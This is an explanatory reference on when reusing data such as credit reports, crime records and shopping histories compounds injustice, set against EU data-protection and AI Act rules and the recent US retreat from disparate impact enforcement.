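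The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a society that gives all its rewards to warriors. Suppose it chooses them by a contest at age 16. Children of warriors usually win because they are better fed and trained. Even if the society raised every child in the same academies, a gifted musician with no talent for fighting would have no way to succeed. Fishkin concludes that a society needs several routes to a good life as well as fair contests.

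Jain and colleagues take Hellman to be concerned with legitimacy and Eidelson with severity. They think reducing severity is more urgent, since even a well-justified test can shut people out of too much.

For credit reports, this means the harm done by one employer's check depends on how many other employers do the same. If one employer in ten rejects people with a default, those people can still apply to the other nine, but if nine in ten do, only one is left. Regulators can use this to decide which reuses of data to restrict first. It gives an individual employer less guidance, because one firm that stops checking barely changes how many employers will consider these applicants.

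### Two police algorithms and the counterfactual test

*Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) compares two systems for deciding where to send police. The first predicts crime from historical records. The second uses cameras spread evenly across the city, and when someone reports a violent crime, it searches nearby footage and directs officers to the scene. Because of segregation and underinvestment, crime is more common in minority neighbourhoods, so both systems send more officers there and innocent residents face more stops and searches.

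Loi and colleagues nevertheless find the first system less fair, and they propose a test to explain why:

1. Identify why the evidence indicates the outcome.
2. Check whether that connection depends on a structural injustice, such as housing segregation.
3. If it does, imagine a similar world without the injustice, and ask whether the evidence would still indicate the outcome.

One test is whether the evidence would work equally well in a just society. If it wouldn't, people should be more cautious about using it to punish or restrict anyone. Camera footage passes because a camera would record a crime equally well in a just society. Historical crime records fail where crime is concentrated because of segregation, but they can pass where it is concentrated for other reasons, such as at a busy station that attracts pickpockets.

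When the aim is to help, failing the test is a reason to use the evidence. Suppose patients in unstable housing benefit less from a drug because they miss appointments. In a fairer society, housing would not predict how well the drug works, so this evidence fails the test. A hospital should hesitate to deny these patients the drug because of it, but has an extra reason to use it to offer them transport or other support. If the drug works less well in people with diabetes for biological reasons, that evidence passes, even if some of them developed diabetes because of injustice.

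Loi and colleagues object that Hellman's argument applies equally to both police systems and so cannot explain the difference between them. She could reply that police have a stronger reason to respond to a violent crime that has just happened than to patrol a street where one might happen, so they can more easily justify adding to an injustice in the first case.

The accounts give different answers in several cases:

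| Decision | Compounds an injustice (Hellman) | Sustains patterned inequality (Eidelson) | Fails the counterfactual test (Loi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting Aliyah for weak skills | Yes | Yes, if many people like her lose out | No |
| A height rule that excludes women | No | Yes | No |
| Patrols based on historical crime records | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Patrols based on cameras | Yes, according to Loi and colleagues | Probably | No |

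Aliyah's case shows a limit of the test. She lacks skills because of an unjust school system, but skills would predict job performance in a just society too, so the test gives no reason to hesitate over rejecting her.

The answer can also depend on guesses about what a society without the injustice would be like. Loi and colleagues think that without racial discrimination, past convictions might well stop predicting future crime. Eidelson thinks a criminal history would surely predict reoffending even if no injustice had affected who has one. Loi and colleagues admit that such judgements are uncertain but say reasonable confidence is enough. There is not yet enough agreement to apply the test confidently to convictions, one of the most widely reused kinds of record.

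### Data taken out of their setting

People also object to employers reading credit reports for a reason unrelated to past injustice. Borrowers let lenders see their payment records for decisions about loans, and employers were not part of that arrangement. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed this kind of objection in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). She argues that each social setting has norms about who may pass on what information about whom, to whom, and on what terms. A patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her illness, but not to tell her employer. If the doctor tells the employer, he violates contextual integrity even if the employer never acts on the information.

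In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that different goods, such as money, medical care and public office, should go to people for different reasons, and that success in one sphere should not automatically bring success in the others. Someone could use this argument to object to credit checks in hiring, on the grounds that money trouble should not decide who gets a job. The objection would apply even if the applicant had freely agreed to show the report, since it concerns how jobs are shared out and not who sees the information.

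Moving data from one context to another does not always compound an injustice. Suppose a video streaming service sells its viewing records to a bank, which charges fans of horror films more because they default slightly more often. The bank is using the data in a very different setting from the one in which people chose their films, but their choices did not result from an earlier injustice.

An employer can also compound an injustice without taking data from another setting. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2017) draws on a 1969 US case in which the court prohibited a paper company's seniority system, which kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs. Suppose such a company once let only white workers operate its machines, and now promotes people by their years on the machines. A white worker with 5 years on the machines will be promoted ahead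 of a Black worker who spent 20 years in the yard and has just moved to the machines. The employer is using its own staff records for promotion, as it always has, but it carries its earlier discrimination forward.

Moving data can also help people. When the immigration service gained access to passport records, it could confirm the citizenship of some voters whom SAVE had wrongly flagged. Nissenbaum's approach allows for this, because a new flow of information may serve a setting's purposes better than the old norms did. Anyone who objects to reuse therefore has to say what the setting is for, and people may disagree about that. An employer may say that hiring has always involved judging character, and that a credit report is evidence of character.

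### The defence of accurate prediction

A defender of the warehouse employer can say that the employer answers only for his own decision, that he applied a relevant standard to everyone, and that the lenders should compensate the people they overcharged. Some philosophers hold that accuracy is what makes a prediction fair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden argues that a risk score must mean the same thing for every group. Benjamin Eva argues that average scores should follow each group's actual rate, because it would be unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier.

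There are practical reasons to repair a wrong where it happened. Suppose an underfunded school leaves 200 pupils a year with weak skills, and a local employer lowers its standard enough to hire 5 of them. The other 195 gain nothing, while better funding could help all 200. The state can also spread the cost across taxpayers, whereas the employer bears it only because victims happened to apply. The 5 it hires may not be the pupils harmed most, who will probably still fall below the lower standard.

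The defence does not apply to every model that predicts something accurately. The health-cost algorithm predicted spending well, but the hospital needed to know who was ill. Fairness also sometimes means ignoring real differences in risk. The encyclopedia entry's example is airports, which screen everyone's bags even though some passengers are much less likely than others to carry something forbidden.

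The original injustice may also never be repaired at its source. Amy's abuser will not pay her higher premium, and Aliyah has to look for work long before anyone improves her old school. Hellman separates the question of how to treat a victim now from the duties to repair past wrongs and build fairer institutions. An employer who supports better school funding still has to decide whether to hire Aliyah.

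The defence is strongest where ignoring a risk would endanger someone or leave a borrower with a debt she cannot repay, and weakest where many people can share the cost and each pay little, as with the extra $10 a year that protects Amy. The warehouse employer's case depends on whether people who have defaulted on a loan do the job any worse, which he may not have checked. In the original example they did not, so he had little reason to turn them away, and even a weak reason to hire them could outweigh it.

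## What the law forbids: unrelated data and unequal effects

An employer who rejects applicants over old loan defaults could break the law in two ways, by using lending records it had no right to use for hiring or by applying a rule that disadvantages one group much more than others without good reason. European law relies heavily on restricting the movement of data between settings, though it also prohibits unjustified unequal effects, under the name of indirect discrimination. American law restricts some uses of credit files but has relied more on prohibiting unjustified unequal effects, wherever the data came from. The federal government has been abandoning that approach since 2025.

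### Purpose limitation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a rule called purpose limitation. An organisation may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not reuse the data in ways incompatible with those purposes.

A new purpose doesn't have to match the old one. The regulation requires organisations to consider how closely the purposes are linked, the setting in which they collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the reuse could affect the person, and any safeguards. A shop can probably use delivery addresses to trace missing parcels, but it would struggle to justify selling the addresses to an insurer that prices by postcode. Consent or a specific law can also permit a reuse. Governments can pass such laws for their own agencies, so the rule often restrains companies more than tax offices. The Dutch fraud register,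 however, had no legal basis.

Whether a reuse of data breaks the purpose limitation rule does not depend on how it affects different groups. The rule can forbid a reuse that affects every group equally and permit one that widens a gap between them.

### The ban on social scoring, element by element

The EU's AI Act adds an outright ban. Article 5(1)(c), which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits what the Act calls social scoring. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the article, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The ban covers a practice only if all of the following are true:

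- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system. An official who adds up points by hand is outside the ban.
- The system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time. A single rating based on one isolated situation will usually not count.
- It does so from their social behaviour or their personal characteristics, whether known, inferred or predicted. The Commission reads both terms broadly, so they include paying debts, obeying traffic rules, income, address and type of car.
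- The score leads, or could lead, to worse treatment. An extra fraud inspection is enough, even if the person suffers no loss.
- The worse treatment occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or it is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

The ban applies to both companies and public bodies, even if another organisation produced the score. It also applies when a person makes the final decision, if the score played a sufficiently important part in it.

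Most disputes about reused data will concern the word "unrelated". The Commission gives these examples from public services:

| Decision | Data it treats as relevant | Data it treats as unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Which tax returns to inspect | Income, property, cars | Social habits, internet connections |
| Which household benefits to check for fraud | Lawfully collected data that bear on the benefit | A spouse's nationality, behaviour on social platforms, performance at work |
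| Which unemployed people to support | Age, education | Marital status, chronic illness, addiction |

Poland once profiled unemployed people in a similar way, and dropped the system as unconstitutional.

The Commission considers whether the data have an apparent connection to the purpose and what people could reasonably expect when they gave the data. A feature can therefore be forbidden even if it improves the prediction. Where the Commission draws the line is open to argument, since addiction could well affect how much help someone needs to find work.

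The ban does not cover lawful scoring for a specific purpose. A bank may judge borrowers by their income, expenses and debts. A car insurer may charge more when a device in the car records speeding, if the increase is proportionate to the risk. A company may check its customers' transactions for fraud. But the Commission lists as unacceptable a life insurer that sets premiums using spending records from a bank, when those records are irrelevant to eligibility for the insurance. Records that a bank may lawfully use to decide on a loan could therefore be unlawful for a life insurer to use. If a regulator investigates, the companies that supply and use the system have to show that the data are related to the purpose of the scoring.

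The Commission's closest example to an employer reading credit reports is a government system that rates citizens partly on how punctually they pay bills and makes it harder for those with low scores to find jobs. An employer who fed applicants' loan records into a model might fall under the ban by the same reasoning, but a manager who simply read the report would not be using an AI system.

### Who answers for a score: two EU judgments

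The GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. When one company calculates a score and another acts on it, each can blame the other. A credit bureau could say that it only produced a number, and a bank could say that its employee made the decision.

The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA estimated how likely people were to repay by comparing them with others with similar characteristics. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that, under the ruling, calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter a contract. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below a certain score clearly draws strongly on it, but this is less clear if the bank interviews them all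 and refuses half.

In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that such customers have a right to meaningful information about how the company produced their score, including the procedures and principles it applied. Giving them a formula they can't understand is not enough. If the company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

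The right to an explanation can help someone discover that data from an unrelated setting counted against her, but it is less useful for finding discrimination. An applicant may learn that her shopping history lowered her score by 40 points, but not whether shopping histories lower scores more in one group than in another.

### Enforcement and the postponed duties

Regulators have had the power to enforce the social scoring ban since August 2025, but none had announced any action over it by March 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Denmark's digital agency has since completed its first inspections under the Act's bans, including some of telemarketing firms (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). The agency supervises the social scoring ban and four others (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis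 efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*), so these inspections may not have involved social scoring. The ban is therefore largely untested, even though companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Many scoring systems that are not banned count as "high-risk", including most that judge creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Their developers must manage risks, check the quality of training data and allow for human oversight. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that these duties were due to start in August 2026 but were postponed by an amendment. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

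### How a US disparate impact case works

Suppose a warehouse hires only people who can lift 100 pounds, an example of a neutral rule from Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026). A Title VII case over this rule would follow the three steps outlined earlier:

1. If 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women pass, a rejected applicant can show that women pass at a quarter of the men's rate.
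2. The employer can prove business necessity if staff regularly lift 100 pounds, but not if the heaviest box weighs 40.
3. Even then, the applicant can win if the employer refuses a less discriminatory alternative, such as using a hoist that the warehouse already owns.

Under disparate impact law, the source of an employer's data makes no difference. The employer who rejected everyone with a loan default would probably lose at the second step, because defaults had no bearing on the work. If defaults did predict theft, he might win, even if unfair lending had caused them all. The law therefore covers only part of systemic discrimination.

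### The federal retreat: what Congress wrote

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. An executive order can't repeal a statute, but it can change what agencies do, and several agencies have since gone further.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. Since 1977 the regulation had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs*. The new version, in force since 21 July 2026, states that the Act contains no such test. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a neutral criterion now breaks the rule only if it works as a proxy and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or harm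 a group. The rule therefore does not cover the unintentional proxies that most concern Prince and Schwarcz.

The rule also narrows a ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The ban now covers words and images, but not decisions about where to open branches or place advertisements. A lender would therefore not break this part of the rule merely by aiming its advertisements at people who resemble its current customers.

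The Bureau relies mainly on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to people's motives. The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. The strongest point in the Bureau's favour is that the Act, unlike Title VII, has no phrase about otherwise harming people's opportunities.

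The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that a Senate report shows Congress had *Griggs* in mind. Regulators and courts then read the Act this way for about 50 years, and Congress amended it several times without objecting. This is good evidence of what legislators expected, but judges who put text above history may give it little weight. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so the Bureau cannot settle the question by itself.

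Two lawsuits now challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. It argues that the rule conflicts with the Act, that the Bureau's cost-benefit analysis was inadequate, and that the 32-day public comment period was too short. It did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other suit in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC represents the plaintiffs in that case, so its account of the rule is not neutral. Neither is the account by industry lawyers at Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), who welcome the rule because it gives lenders more certainty and lets them use machine-learning models with more confidence.

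The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, followed in August 2026. It will no longer bring disparate impact claims under the same lending Act, according to its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*. It will also stop treating discrimination as an "unfair" practice under its general powers, an approach it began in 2022 that could have covered data reuse in industries with no discrimination law of their own.

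### The constitutional argument

The government also argues that disparate impact law forces businesses to discriminate, because the safest way to avoid a lawsuit over unequal results is to adjust the results by race. The Constitution bars the government from discriminating by race, so, on this view, it also bars the government from making others do so. The FTC takes the argument from Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The pressure that the government describes does exist. In *Ricci*, the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because it feared a disparate impact suit, and the Supreme Court ruled that this discriminated against the people who had done well.

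The pressure on employers to count by race depends on how easily they can defend a sound test. If the defence were cheap and reliable, they would have no need to count. The FTC thinks the defence often gives little protection, but it cites a dissenting judge and two legal commentators, not figures on how often employers with sound tests lose. The National Women's Law Center (2026) holds that the threat of such suits has led employers to examine their selection criteria more rigorously. The threat probably has both effects, and neither side has measured which is larger.

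The FTC also quotes Justice Clarence Thomas, who objected that a disparity inside an institution may reflect disparities outside it. His point accurately describes most of the cases in this reference. Defenders of the doctrine can accept it, because the doctrine requires an employer to justify only the rule that brings the outside disparity into its decisions, not the outside disparity itself.

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises federal agencies on the law, concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII is unconstitutional. The office would keep a much weaker version of the doctrine. According to Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, the office presumes that background checks, aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements are job-related. Workers would have to prove that a practice caused the disparity and that an alternative would serve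 the employer equally well, including on cost. L&E Global (2026) reports that employers would be liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible link to the job.

*Griggs* itself would be hard to win on these terms, since the rule the Supreme Court struck down in that case was a diploma requirement. The opinion also fits poorly with the statute, which puts the burden of proving business necessity on the employer. The opinion relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a recent decision in which the Supreme Court narrowed a similar kind of liability in voting law. The main uncertainty is whether the Court would extend that reasoning to employment.

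The EEOC has sent its plan to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that other agencies could keep using the guidelines.

### What survives

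Workers can still bring disparate impact suits under Title VII, because Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* calls the Justice Department's opinion a significant shift in the government's position but not a change in the law. The loss of federal enforcement still has a large practical effect, because a rejected applicant seldom knows how other applicants fared, while a federal agency can demand the records before it decides whether to sue.

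The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision, although the housing department has proposed repealing its own disparate impact regulation. The Act applies to mortgages, home equity loans and other credit tied to a home, so the CFPB's change matters most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business lending.

For those loans, a borrower's protection depends largely on where they live. New Jersey recently adopted detailed regulations that apply disparate impact to lending, housing and employment. California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York also have strong laws, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. A nationwide lender may find it simpler to meet the strictest state's standard everywhere, but a local lender in a state without strong laws doesn't have that reason to meet it.

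### Credit reporting law and two hiring lawsuits

The closest American counterpart to purpose limitation is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. It allows companies to supply reports on people only for listed purposes, but the list is broad and includes credit, insurance and employment. An employer needs the applicant's written permission, and must give her a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it. She can dispute errors, but the Act gives her no right to object that an accurate entry resulted from unfair lending.

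Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the hiring software company Workday in 2023 after employers that used its software rejected him more than 100 times. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let his disparate impact claims go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, which the EEOC had supported. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software disadvantages anyone.

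Two job applicants sued Eightfold in a California state court in January 2026, saying that it compiled information about them and scored them for employers without letting them see or correct the results. They argue that this makes the company a credit reporting agency under the law. Eightfold has denied gathering data from social media and says it uses only what candidates share or employers provide. If the applicants are right, they can win without showing that any group did worse than another. A win would give people notice and a chance to correct mistakes, but it would not stop an employer from using an accurate score that disadvantages a protected group.

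### One lender under both systems

Suppose a lender offers personal loans of 5,000 euros or dollars. Its model uses applicants' income and debts, their supermarket loyalty-card records, and data from their social media accounts. It approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 420 of 1,000 from an equally creditworthy group B, a ratio of 0.70. Without the shopping and social media data, it would approve 600 from group A and 510 from group B, a ratio of 0.85, and the default rate would rise only from 4.0% to 4.1%.

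In the EU, the lender has several problems before anyone calculates a ratio:

- The Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, forbids lenders to take information from social networks when they assess creditworthiness.
- Shoppers joined the loyalty scheme for discounts, so using their records to judge loans probably breaks purpose limitation unless they freely agreed to it.
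- The score may count as banned social scoring. The lender could reply that spending is relevant to whether someone can afford a loan. That is a fair argument for a customer's total monthly spending, but a weak one for her choice of biscuits.
- If the score largely decides the outcome, an applicant can invoke the GDPR's limits on automated decisions and ask for an explanation.

In the US, no general federal rule stops the lender from using such data. Until July 2026, Regulation B would have required the lender to justify the gap, and the alternative model, which is almost as accurate and much less unequal, would have been strong evidence against the lender. Now a borrower who sues under the federal lending Act must first persuade a judge that the CFPB has misread the Act. She could instead sue under state law in New Jersey, or under the Fair Housing Act if the loan were secured on her home.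 The lender must still tell her why it refused her. If a data broker sold the shopping records for use in lending decisions, she may also be able to see and dispute them under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

Suppose the lender approved both groups at the same rate. Nobody would have a claim under disparate impact law, but the European limits on data would still apply. If the lender instead used only income and debts and the ratio was still 0.70, the limits on data would be little help, because lenders are supposed to use that information. The applicant would need a law about effects, such as European law on indirect discrimination. If that law applied, the lender would have to show that its criteria were an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim.

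Restrictions on moving data therefore block some reuses that harm no particular group, and don't address bias in records that a decision-maker is entitled to use. A law about effects can cover that bias and allow those reuses, but someone has to measure the effects.

### Testing for bias requires sensitive data

To calculate the ratio of 0.70, the lender has to know which applicants belong to group B. If the groups are ethnic, the GDPR makes this difficult, because it treats ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories that organisations may process only under narrow exceptions. Sex and age are not on the list, so testing for those is easier. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems process special categories when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, if other data would not be enough. They must delete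 the data afterwards.

In the US, auditors who lack data on borrowers' race have relied on estimates such as BISG. The FTC now calls such methods "dodgy", and lists the four-fifths rule among other suspect ones. Its complaint about errors has some basis, but the errors don't always exaggerate discrimination. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and an auditor assigns 20% of each to the wrong group, regardless of who got a loan. With true approval rates of 60% and 42%, the auditor will see

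- group A: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 42 = 56.4%
- group B: 0.8 × 42 + 0.2 × 60 = 45.6%

Inaccurate data make the ratio appear to be 0.81, just enough to pass the four-fifths rule, when the true ratio is 0.70.

Employers may soon have less data as well. According to CUPA-HR (2026), an association of university personnel officers, the EEOC proposed in July 2026 to end the reports in which large employers count their staff by race and sex, along with the related duty to keep records. The law firm Jackson Lewis advises employers not to dismantle their data collection too soon, since they also use it to check for adverse impact and to test AI hiring tools. Employers may still hesitate to keep collecting the data, because a record of a disparity they failed to fix could help a plaintiff, and fixing it could now lead to an accusation of racial balancing.

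Privacy law also guards against a real risk, because a company that holds a list of its customers' ethnic origins could misuse it or have it stolen. One compromise is to let a separate body hold the data on protected traits. The lender sends that body the scores and gets back only the approval rates for each group. Purpose limitation would then help the audit, because neither organisation could lawfully use data collected for testing to decide who gets a loan.
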